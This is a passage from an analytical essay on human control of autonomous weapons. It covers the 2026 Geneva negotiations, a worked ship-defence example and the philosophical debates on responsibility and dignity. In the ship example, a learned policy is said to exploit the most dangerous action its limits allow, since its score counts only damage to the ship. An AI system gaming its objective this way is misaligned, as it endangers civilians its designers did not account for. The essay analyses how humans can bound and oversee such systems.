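The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in its Directive 3000.09. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, explains that the appropriate level varies with the system, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A defence against drones may need less human input during the engagement than a loitering munition in a complex urban area. The American standard can rank these two weapons in the same order as the other accounts do. It also resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels, except that under the American standard no international rule fixes in advance which weapon needs which level.

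Mako and Al-Thani give two main American arguments against a fixed standard. One threshold can't suit every weapon and threat, and too much attention to technical control can obscure the accountability of commanders and operators. The first is a strong argument against requiring a human to approve every shot, but Amoroso and Tamburrini don't propose that. The second is weaker, because it's harder to hold commanders accountable for what a weapon did if they couldn't have limited it. Mako and Al-Thani themselves warn that flexible judgment can become oversight in name only when a system produces too many targets. They suggest minimum reviews and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

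The directive does contain some firm requirements. Horowitz and Scharre list several from its 2012 version, including realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, time limits on a system's operation and clear procedures for switching functions off. These could keep an untested swarm out of service even if its commander believed it was safe.

In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations considered this insufficient to protect civilians or uphold international law. The proposed wording describes a person's honesty and diligence but sets no condition for the machine.

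Suppose a commander carefully studies everything known about the city and honestly concludes that launching the munition is lawful. That could satisfy "good faith human judgement and care", even though nobody can recall the munition or check the vehicle it finds. Roff and Moyes would probably object that the commander's information may be out of date by the time the munition strikes. An operator who honestly tries to judge each item on the list in three seconds has also acted in good faith, and perhaps with all the care that the pace allows. Holland Michel's standard would still forbid the approvals, because the problem is the pace, which someone else may have set.

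But good faith would also forbid some uses of weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account counts as controlled. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both tracking and tracing, but isn't acting in good faith.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the Geneva drafts includes both ideas. Read strictly, it would forbid using a controllable weapon carelessly and launching one that nobody can control, even if the decision to launch was careful. But "context-appropriate" also allows much of the flexibility that the United States wants. A government could still argue that a ship's gun needs no approval for each shot, and most of these accounts would support that argument.

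## Can people control a weapon whose tactics they did not write?

When a ship's defences fire without anyone approving each shot, people may still have decided whom or what to attack and left software to work out how. Suppose an officer studies forty contacts on a radar screen, concludes that they are hostile drones and orders the defences to stop them. She has chosen the targets, and the software only has to work out which interceptor to send against which drone, and when. In the Geneva wording, those forty drones are probably a "specific group of targets".

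A learned policy can work within this division if engineers restrict its output to pairings of interceptors with drones on the officer's list, so that it cannot fire at anything else. In the earlier example with two interceptors and two drones, a badly trained policy might choose the worst of the four plans, but it could not target a rescue helicopter unless the officer's list contained one.

### Tactics that change who is in danger

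The division holds only if the software may not add to the list. If ten more contacts appear during the attack and the software treats them as targets because they resemble the first forty, it is selecting targets. Whether or not she meant to, the officer has then approved a category of targets.

A tactic can also put people at risk without adding any targets. The policy that fired over the village endangered people through its timing, and steering can do the same. Suppose the policy can also steer the ship, and it has learned in training that turning broadside lets more guns fire. The turn leaves a fishing boat between the ship and the drones. None of the ship's weapons points at the boat, but a drone that strikes the first large object in its path will now hit it.

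Even choosing which interceptor goes after which drone can decide who gets hurt. If the score counts only damage to the ship, stopping a drone headed for the fishing boat does not improve the score, so the policy is not trained to use an interceptor on it. The enemy is responsible for attacking the boat, but the people who wrote the score have determined that its crew will get no help.

So before people leave tactics to a machine, they need to ask whether the available tactics differ significantly in whom they endanger or how much. If they don't, it matters little who or what chooses. If they do, someone has to include the difference in the score or rule out some tactics.

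### Where people can exert control

| Point of control | What people settle | What they leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Score and simulator | What counts as a good result, and the enemies and surroundings used in training | The tactic that achieves the result |
| Testing | Whether the policy is good enough in stated conditions | Its actions in any other conditions |
| Freezing the policy | That the version in use is the version people tested | Each action, which still varies with the sensor data |
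| Operating limits | Types of target, area, duration and number of engagements | Everything inside those limits |
| Named group behaviours | What the group is doing, and when it changes | Each vehicle's part in it |
| Stopping the attack | When it ends | Everything before that, including shots already on their way |

Different people exert control at these points, often months apart. The engineers choose the score without knowing about any particular fishing boat, and the captain who can see the boat can't change the score. Operating limits are especially important because they let someone who knows the situation restrict a policy that other people trained.

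Limits can also be enforced by a separate program that checks each proposed shot against the permitted area and the number of shots left, and blocks any shot that would exceed them. This program can be short enough for people to read, even if nobody can understand the neural network that proposed the shot. It still needs correct information. It can enforce a limit on area much more reliably than a rule against hitting civilians, because a target's location is easier to determine than whether the target is a civilian.

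### Frozen and adapting policies

A frozen policy's parameters stay fixed, but its actions still vary with the sensor data and, in some policies, with a memory of the past few minutes. Freezing ensures that test results apply to the version in use, and investigators can later replay the same data to find out why the policy fired.

The disadvantage of freezing a policy is that a trick that defeats it once will work again. A policy that keeps learning in the field might correct the mistake, but it could also learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a hundred drones attack from the north over three days and none from the south. An adapting policy may learn to keep nothing in reserve for the south, although nobody has tested the changed policy or decided to accept the risk.

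A compromise is to collect data in the field, retrain the policy ashore and test the new version before anyone uses it. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, would have states review any modification that significantly changes a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. A new way of assigning interceptors could easily qualify. A navy that retrained its policy every week might then need weekly reviews, and the time they took would limit how quickly it could adapt.

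### Giving orders to a group

Verbruggen distinguishes a swarm from other groups of robots partly by how people direct it. The operator steers the whole group or parts of it, not each vehicle, and can do this by choosing from a list of named behaviours, such as "spread out", "guard this point" and "return". The commanders in DARPA's OFFSET exercises gave tasks to more than a hundred vehicles in much the same way.

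A short list of behaviours makes the operator's choice manageable. If thirty vehicles form three subgroups and each subgroup can have one of five behaviours, there are 125 possible orders. If the operator had to choose one of five actions for each vehicle separately, there would be about 9 × 10²⁰. Engineers can also test each of the five behaviours. They should test the 20 possible switches between them too, because a group may be most disorderly halfway through a switch.

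A commander who orders a learned tactic by name, such as "guard this point", can't tell from the name alone how the group will carry it out. The vehicles might all stay within 200 metres of the point, or half of them might go 3 kilometres out to meet an approaching drone. The commander controls the group only if the name comes with limits, such as a maximum distance from the point and a rule on whether the vehicles may fire.

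An order also has to reach every vehicle in the swarm. Verbruggen explains that swarms with a central planner are slow to distribute commands. In swarms without one, the vehicles may vote, hold a kind of auction or simply react to their neighbours. If only 27 of 30 vehicles receive an order to return, the other three may continue their old task. Storing limits in each vehicle is safer, because its permission to fire then expires even if no further message gets through.

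### The measures in the Geneva drafts

The December draft lists five measures by which states "should ensure" context-appropriate human judgement and control:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
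- No significant change of mission parameters by the system without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- Timely deactivation, "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

Most of these measures concern the limits of an attack and who can change or end it, so they suit a weapon whose tactics nobody wrote. Complying with them doesn't require predicting the order in which an interceptor group will attack its targets. But they leave gaps. The fourth measure uses "and/or", for example, so the munition circling over a city for two hours could satisfy it with a timer, although nobody could call the munition back.

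Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the December draft moved the standard of judgement and control from the section on existing humanitarian law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons. This gave some support to people who see the standard as a new requirement. By July 2026 the measures had become paragraph 36 of a draft report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered to the delegates on 1 September, described one of the measures as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. The ICRC considered the paragraph's level of detail essential.

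The report that the group adopted on 4 September still requires human judgement and specifies how people are to exercise it. The group's chair, In den Bosch, said so a week later when he presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. But Human Rights Watch lists several cuts to the report, three of which affect learned tactics.

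One change removed the references to design and development. The December draft had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the design, development and use of a weapon. People choose a learned policy's score and simulator during development, so this cut weakens the text at the stage where the tactics originate. It doesn't remove that stage altogether, because In den Bosch also mentioned measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle.

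Another cut removed the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A United Nations transcript records that on 3 September In den Bosch had said some delegations didn't regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed under humanitarian law, and that he had tried to save the paragraph by adding explanations. By his summary, the remaining text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A navy could probably meet that requirement for a ship's learned defence policy without being able to explain why the policy chose a particular drone first.

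The third cut removed the December draft's reference to ethical considerations from the measure on the chain of command. A commander who assessed only legality might accept a tactic that lawfully left the fishing boat undefended.

The word order also changed. The December draft put "human" before "judgement and control", while In den Bosch and Türkiye both spoke in September of "control and human judgment". Read literally, the September wording could allow a machine to supply the control as long as a human supplies the judgement. Docherty had asked delegates to link "human" to both words, probably for this reason. Her organisation still reads the adopted report as affirming human control.

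### What Türkiye thinks 36D allows

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the adoption that sub-paragraph 36D, on mission parameters, does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that the report's references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of use.

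Türkiye's reading of 36D is compatible with Docherty's description of the draft, because she describes who may change the parameters and Türkiye describes what the machine may do within them. On both accounts, a policy could learn a new way of pairing interceptors with drones during an attack, as long as the types of target, the area and the other parameters stayed the same. The provision therefore doesn't require a frozen policy.

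Almost everything then depends on how broadly a commander may set the parameters. The order "Fire only at drones, within 5 kilometres, for 20 minutes" leaves a machine little room to choose whom to endanger. A human can also authorise "Protect yourself against any threat" in advance, but a vehicle following that instruction might treat a nervous coastguard crew as a threat. This concern matters because Türkiye's statement mentions self-protection, although the statement gives one country's understanding and the other delegations didn't have to share it.

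How much change the system may make by itself is also unclear. The December draft forbade it to modify the parameters "significantly". On 3 September, In den Bosch said the draft now used "material" throughout, because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is hardly clearer. Extending a 20-minute attack by two minutes might be harmless on an empty sea but disastrous if a ferry is due. A limit that the system can't change at all would avoid this ambiguity.

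States can still settle these points. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

### A ship, sixty drones and a fishing boat

Suppose a ship has a learned policy that assigns interceptors to drones. Engineers have tested and frozen it. The captain can see a fishing boat 3 kilometres away and sets limits before she switches the defence on. For the next 20 minutes, it may fire at most 80 times, and only at drones within 5 kilometres of the ship that match a stored profile. It may not intercept anything within a kilometre of the boat. A separate program blocks any shot that would break these limits, and an officer can stop the defence at any time.

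Sixty drones appear at 5 kilometres, flying at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds, too soon for anyone to approve each shot. But the captain has already made one of the hardest decisions by drawing the circle round the fishing boat, and the policy can't reverse it. If the policy normally stops 95 per cent of drones, three of the sixty get through on average. Suppose the best place to intercept 12 of them is inside the circle, and intercepting them elsewhere lowers the chance of stopping each one to 80 per cent. The average number that get through then rises to 4.8. To protect the fishing crew, the captain has accepted that nearly two more drones will reach her ship on average.

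The circle has to move with the boat. At 5 metres a second, the boat covers 500 metres during the attack and could cover 6 kilometres in the 20 minutes. If the program never updates the circle the captain drew, the circle may soon protect only empty sea. If the program follows the boat by radar, the crew's safety depends on the radar not losing the boat.

Now suppose the policy ignores the nearest drones for half a minute and fires at those behind them, which the officer has never seen it do. This could be a clever tactic or a malfunction, and she can't tell which in time. If she stops it, a simpler program takes over and lets 20 drones through. If she lets it continue, about five get through when the policy is working and 40 when it is failing. Stopping it lets fewer drones through on average only if the chance of failure is above about 43 per cent, and unfamiliar behaviour rarely makes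 failure that likely.

She has a much better reason to stop the defence if a second boat appears that the limits don't cover. She can recognise that danger without understanding the tactic. A stop button is therefore more useful for enforcing the purpose of the limits than for correcting the policy's tactics. However, it can't recall an interceptor unless engineers have built in that ability.

### Does the ship pass the tests of tracking and tracing?

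Tracking requires a system to respond to the morally relevant facts. The policy alone doesn't do this, because its score counts only damage to the ship. But the policy and the separate program together track the captain's reasons in two respects. They would avoid a different stretch of water if the boat were 2 kilometres further north, and would use the whole area if there were no boat.

The defence doesn't track every boat. If the radar can't detect a small wooden one, the defence behaves as if the sea were empty. A more awkward case is three of the drones turning towards the fishing boat. The captain would presumably want to save the crew, but the policy gives those drones no value, and the circle forbids interceptions close to the boat, including any that might save it. The circle protects the crew in most situations, but here it would leave them undefended. The captain could have written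 an exception only if someone had thought of the case beforehand.

Tracing requires the captain to understand the defence well enough to answer for it. She needs to know such things as the size of the attacks it has faced in tests, but she doesn't have to predict which drone the policy will target first. If the tests involved at most forty drones and the manufacturer never told her, she misunderstands what she has switched on, and tracing fails unless someone else understands it and accepts responsibility. If she knew about this limit and used the defence anyway because the alternative was worse, she can reasonably answer for that choice.

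According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation at the Geneva talks wanted to keep human control in paragraph 36 for a related reason. It argued that such control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operations lead to a war crime. On the ship, that would require records of who set the limits, who approved the tests and what each of them knew.

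### Is it enough to set the bounds beforehand?

People who think humans can control such a weapon can point out that the December draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, but had no such rule about tactics. Commanders have always given orders without knowing exactly how their subordinates would carry them out, and the captain of a ship with a Phalanx gun can't foresee every burst it will fire. She does need to know that anything the weapon may do is acceptable.

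Bounds can give her that knowledge even if the tactic is a complete surprise. Suppose every shot the limits allow has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the fishing boat. The chance that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, so eighty shots together have at most a 0.8 per cent chance of hitting it. This is true whatever order the policy fires in, and even if the risks are linked, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to explain the neural network.

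The calculation requires the highest risk of any permitted shot, but an average is easier to get from tests. Suppose shots have an average 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the boat, but those that meet a drone just outside the circle round the boat have a 1 in 500 chance. If those shots are also the best at stopping drones, training will have taught the policy to favour them. Eighty of them could have up to a 16 per cent chance of hitting the boat. Human users may stay well inside a limit out of caution, but training doesn't teach a policy to do so unless the score rewards it. People who set bounds for such a policy should assume that it will use the most dangerous action they allow.

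Bounds can also go out of date. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. Tanks, missiles and other objects that are military by nature are much less likely to change in this way. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects, and regretted that the July draft no longer included this restriction. The restriction would work well for the ship, because a hostile drone is still a military objective at the end of the 100 seconds. A fishing boat that passes information to the attackers may have stopped doing so by the time a weapon reaches it.

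Governments disagree about who should decide whether such bounds are sufficient. Russia told the preparatory committee that states should choose the specific forms and methods of control themselves, while Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. According to the Lieber Institute, several states pressed in March for binding language requiring human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. A title and summary on the Lieber Institute site present the final report as buying time and doing little more than restating humanitarian law. If that is right, a captain must still work out for herself how tight her limits must be.

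For the ship at sea, the argument for control beforehand is convincing if the captain knows the worst that the limits allow, the limits last only minutes, and a program that the policy can't alter enforces them. She should still keep the stop button in case there is a boat she didn't know about. These conditions would be much harder to meet in a crowded harbour. If forty fishing boats were within 5 kilometres of the ship, circles with a one-kilometre radius around each would have a combined area of 126 square kilometres, while the defended area is 79. Depending on how much the circles overlapped, the policy might have almost nowhere left to intercept a drone. The captain would have to shrink the circles and accept more risk to the crews, or keep the strict limits and lose most of her defence.

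## Is it wrong to let a learned system decide to kill?

A weapon can stay within every limit its commander set and still kill someone no person chose. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether that is wrong in itself, even when the victim is a lawful target. Some critics think nobody can fairly be held responsible for such a death, and others think it violates the victim's dignity. Defenders reply that machines might kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do.

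### Who answers for the dead?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary products. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions, written or implied, tell users what to expect, which gives them the control that makes it fair to hold them responsible.

A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

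The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. The aircraft's software may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

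1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for each death, because we owe at least that to our enemies and their families.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control.
3. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers and its commander control what it attacks.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, because nothing we could do to it would count as punishment.
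5. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon that is sufficiently autonomous.

Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Punishing the machine, he argues, would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. But such a machine would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would gain nothing. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to be held responsible for them.

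How far Sparrow's argument applies to learned weapons depends on what "autonomous" means. He accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer took that risk, and he says the same of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. His argument is about future machines that act on something like their own desires and values. A policy that assigns interceptors to drones has no such desires or values and only optimizes a score that people chose. Today's learned weapons therefore seem closer to artillery than to children, even when their behaviour is hard to predict.

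Freezing a policy before deployment narrows the responsibility gap further, because the gap in Matthias's lift example arose from the lift continuing to learn after its makers had finished with it. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, likewise holds that a legal review of a weapon before use can be meaningful if the system has stopped learning, but not if it keeps changing in the field.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that even Sparrow's future machines would leave no gap in responsibility. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them. Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent at best, and Simpson and Müller think the same is true of giving one to a machine.

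Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, similarly concludes that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for wrongful harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Miller adds that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility.

Some philosophers distinguish control over a particular death from control over a risk. A commander may have no control over which vehicle a weapon attacks, but she decides whether to expose everyone in the area to the weapon. She is therefore answerable for that risk, meaning she must explain and justify taking it. Whether she also deserves blame depends on how large the risk was and how good her reasons were.

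One difficulty is that she can answer only for risks she could have known about, although any commander should know that tests can't find every flaw. Another is what she can tell the families of the surrendering soldiers. Sparrow believes the families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. "I accepted a small chance that this would happen" is a poor answer, though a family whose relative was killed by a stray shell gets no better one.

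### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons would cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame. They compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to a required level of reliability, the "tolerance level". If a once-in-300-years rainstorm destroys a well-built bridge, the deaths are nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. They argue that it could likewise be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants.

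They require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that engineers have made the risk as low as technology allows. This conflicts with Sparrow's view less than it seems to, because he grants that war involves accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible.

The comparison with bridges has weaknesses, though. Unlike the weather a bridge must withstand, an enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails, so the weapon's error rate in tests may be a poor guide to its error rate in war. Bridge inspectors also usually answer to the people who cross the bridge. Simpson and Müller want governments to test and license these weapons, but the civilians most at risk live in another country and have no influence over the inspectors.

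Even if someone can fairly answer for every attack, people may refuse to. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers it the most pressing ethical risk that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. That would be a failure of the commanders, and armies could respond to it by naming in advance the person who answers for each use of a weapon. (Whether a court could convict that person is a separate, legal question.)

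### Does dignity require a human decision?

The argument from dignity would apply even if someone accepted full responsibility and the weapon never hit a civilian:

1. It is wrong to kill a person deliberately unless someone has judged that this killing is justified.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can make that judgement.
3. An autonomous weapon kills without anyone having made it about the particular victim.
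4. Using such a weapon against people therefore wrongs them, even if they are lawful targets.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, bases a version of this argument on the human rights to life and due process. He concludes that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, raised many objections to these weapons in a 2013 report and called on countries to suspend work on them. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists both men among those who base their arguments on human dignity.

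Miller defends the claim that machines can't make the judgement. He argues that software can't respond to a moral reason as a moral reason and can only follow non-moral substitutes for it. His example is a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and aren't close to other two-legged figures. A soldier who has raised his hands but still has a rifle on his back fits that description.

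War has long involved killing people whom nobody considered individually, which is a difficulty for the argument from dignity. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't weigh the life of each soldier in it. If dignity requires weighing each life, artillery is wrong too, and few critics of autonomous weapons want to claim that. They could reply that an officer judged that this trench should come under fire at this time. But if one judgement can cover everyone in the trench, it could also cover the targets of an autonomous weapon that searches the same trench for two minutes.

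Anti-personnel mines are a better comparison for the critics. Whoever buries a mine makes no judgement about the person who steps on it a year later, who may be a soldier or a child. Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Many states have banned them under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. Some autonomous weapons resemble the shell and others the mine, depending on how much can change between the human judgement and the death. On this reading, the dignity argument is strong against a weapon that hunts for people over a city for hours but weak against one tightly limited in time and place.

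Sparrow proposes a deeper difference in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He argues that using autonomous weapons, unlike using accepted ones, fails to convey respect for enemy combatants or even conveys disrespect. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that this difference is illusory.

Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. They say only someone with a romantic attachment to chivalry still thinks artillery is unethical in itself, and they expect people to get used to robots too, as people did to self-checkout tills. But familiarity doesn't make a weapon acceptable, since states banned mines long after soldiers had got used to them.

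The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, one of the critics Sharkey names, essentially argues that an autonomous weapon does nothing to its victims' dignity that other weapons don't. People who live in fear of bombing are no better off if the bomber has a crew. This objection is reasonable if violating someone's dignity means humiliating or terrorising them. But people can be wronged without feeling it. If a judge convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin, the verdict is correct and he may never find out how she reached it, but he still had a right to a proper hearing.

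The traditional law of war, however, allows an army to attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, without a hearing or any examination of what each has done. Asaro's appeal to due process is therefore more convincing for police work, to which he also applies it, and for people whose status is in doubt. It also counts against some killings that humans approve, because an operator who confirms a name on a list every few seconds hardly considers whether each person should be killed.

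### Could machines kill fewer people wrongly?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case in favour of these weapons, in a 2009 book and later articles. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a weapon would cause fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers do, it is permissible to use it.
2. Soldiers kill some people wrongly because they are afraid, angry or exhausted.
3. A machine has no such feelings and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself.
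4. Machines could therefore come to obey the law of war better than soldiers, and it would then be permissible to use them.

The idea that robots could behave more ethically than humans in war has support outside the arms industry. In a 2011 speech that Asaro quotes, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, said that a robot could be programmed to behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human. He added that it might be technically impossible to make one comply reliably with the law.

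Fear is only one cause of wrongful killing, and a machine that feels none can still mistake a walking stick for a rifle. It also feels no mercy, just as it feels no anger. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they target, and that this weakens moral restraint. If so, the users' indifference might cancel out the benefit of removing fear and anger from the decision to kill.

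Removing the need for self-protection also doesn't require autonomy. Someone who flies a drone from a distant base is in no immediate danger and can wait to see what a stranger is carrying. A fair comparison should therefore set an autonomous weapon against the best practical human-controlled arrangement, such as a remote pilot with good software. Autonomy adds something when jamming or lack of time rules that arrangement out.

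Arkin's test, as Simpson and Müller describe it, is whether fewer lives are lost overall. They consider this too permissive and use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why. In a population of 20 million, 40 people are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, so 20 die. Another cuts the toll to 11 by making the risk five times as high for one million people. Most of us would object to the second policy, although it saves more lives, because it sacrifices some people for others.

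The same can happen in war. Suppose an all-human force would lose 100 of its own soldiers and kill 40 enemy civilians, while a robotic force would lose nobody and kill 60 civilians. Total deaths fall from 140 to 60, but only because the army has moved some of its risk onto civilians. Simpson and Müller would forbid this. They would allow robots that killed 30 civilians, because both groups would then be safer, even though the soldiers would benefit more.

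### What evidence would settle it?

To support Arkin's argument, researchers would need to compare wrongful deaths caused by autonomous weapons and by people in similar conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Suppose people wrongly kill someone in one attack in 100 and the machine in one in 200. Researchers would need about 4,700 attacks of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold. They would also need independent investigators on the ground, because a system that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will record the death as a success.

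The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate per attack. If a machine errs half as often per attack but makes attacking so easy that an army attacks three times as often, wrongful deaths rise by half.

No such comparison appears to be public as of October 2026. Simpson and Müller describe Arkin's optimism and his critics' pessimism as best estimates, and public information hasn't improved much on those estimates since. The Zaporizhzhia strike is only one case. The ICRC is pessimistic. In June 2026, its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* said that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts had produced "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. It gives no figures, and people still choose most targets in those wars, so the statement is a reason to distrust promises about precision,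 but it doesn't show how autonomous weapons perform.

If the evidence did eventually favour the machines, it would largely answer the argument about responsibility. A commander who chose the weapon because it wrongly kills half as many people would have an excellent justification, though someone would still have to give it for each mistake.

It would not answer the argument from dignity, which also applies when no mistake is made. Someone who accepts that argument has to decide how much weight to give it. If the right to a human decision is absolute, no number of saved lives can outweigh it. But if switching to machines would cut wrongful deaths from 100 to 50, it is hard to explain to the 50 people who would be saved why they must die so that a human makes the decisions. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that some people might sincerely prefer a higher risk of death at human hands, but they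 doubt that this aversion to machines would last.

### A drone, a crew, a person

When the target is another drone, nobody dies if the shot works as intended, so there is no victim whose dignity the weapon could violate. People can still die if debris falls on a village or the target turns out to be a rescue helicopter, but a commander can answer for those risks much as she would with any other air defence. The argument that autonomous weapons could reduce wrongful deaths is also strongest here, because an armed drone that gets through may kill people.

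A vehicle with a crew is harder to classify, because the software looks for a tank but the attack also kills the people inside. Simpson and Müller thought in 2016 that within a decade weapons might reliably tell armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary vehicles by their distinctive heat and shape. They were also hopeful about recognising pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns, but that seems much riskier, because a water pump on the back of a truck could look like a gun. Even when the target is a tank, its crew may be trying to surrender, and a weapon that recognises only the tank will attack anyway.

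Whether a person on foot is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and sometimes on what they intend. A fighter becomes an unlawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, although his uniform and rifle look the same. Small error rates also matter more in a crowd. Suppose a crowd of 1,000 people includes 20 fighters, and software marks 95 per cent of the fighters but also 2 per cent of the civilians. It will mark 19 fighters and about 20 civilians. The same software would do far less harm in a desert with no civilians, but its users can't always know that none are there.

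The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those with unpredictable effects. It would restrict the others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. In its June paper, the ICRC objects to "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", a concern that is greatest when the target is a person. Miller would instead prohibit weapons with no human on the loop, but might accept some supervised ones under strict conditions.

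Under the ICRC's rule, a weapon could lawfully kill four soldiers in a tank but not one soldier walking beside it. This would be a serious inconsistency if dignity were the only reason for the rule, because the lives of the four are worth just as much. The rule makes more sense if it also depends on how reliably a person can judge targets in advance. A person can judge in advance that tanks in a certain area are legitimate targets, because a tank stays a military object, but nobody can judge every armed man in a town as reliably.

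If a weapon ever proved better than people at telling fighters from civilians, this ban would lead to avoidable deaths, and its supporters would have to defend it on grounds of dignity alone. Nobody has yet publicly shown that such a weapon exists.

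## Does military competition force humans out of the decision?

A government may accept every moral objection to autonomous weapons and still fear an enemy that accepts none of them. That fear usually takes the form of an argument about speed:

1. The side that decides faster usually wins.
2. Waiting for a human to approve an attack takes time.
3. A side that waits will therefore lose to a side that doesn't.
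4. No state is willing to lose, so each will stop waiting, even if all of them would rather keep humans in the decision.

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that decided faster, "even if they're bad". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes him and calls the problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they take the same steps. *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas) claims that speed is already pushing people out of battlefield decisions, "not because anyone has chosen this". But people still choose to buy autonomous weapons and switch them on, and jamming has been a stronger reason than speed for making attack drones in Ukraine autonomous.

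### Hyperwar and the battlefield "singularity"

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, popularised the word "hyperwar" in a 2017 article. Their definition, quoted by the American Security Project, is a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd described. According to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017), the article portrays this kind of war through vivid vignettes. These illustrate the forecast but aren't evidence for it, and Husain had a commercial interest in AI.

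Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reports that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) foresaw a "singularity" at which the human mind can't keep up with the pace of combat. They expected commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Kania also found no agreed PLA theory of AI in warfare. Al Majalla's *Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Power* adds that PLA commanders like centralised control, which could encourage them to keep humans involved. Another government would therefore be wrong to treat these writings as proof that China has decided to delegate combat decisions to machines.

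Scharre himself told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that war might take several decades to reach the limits of human speed.

### What British officials are reconsidering

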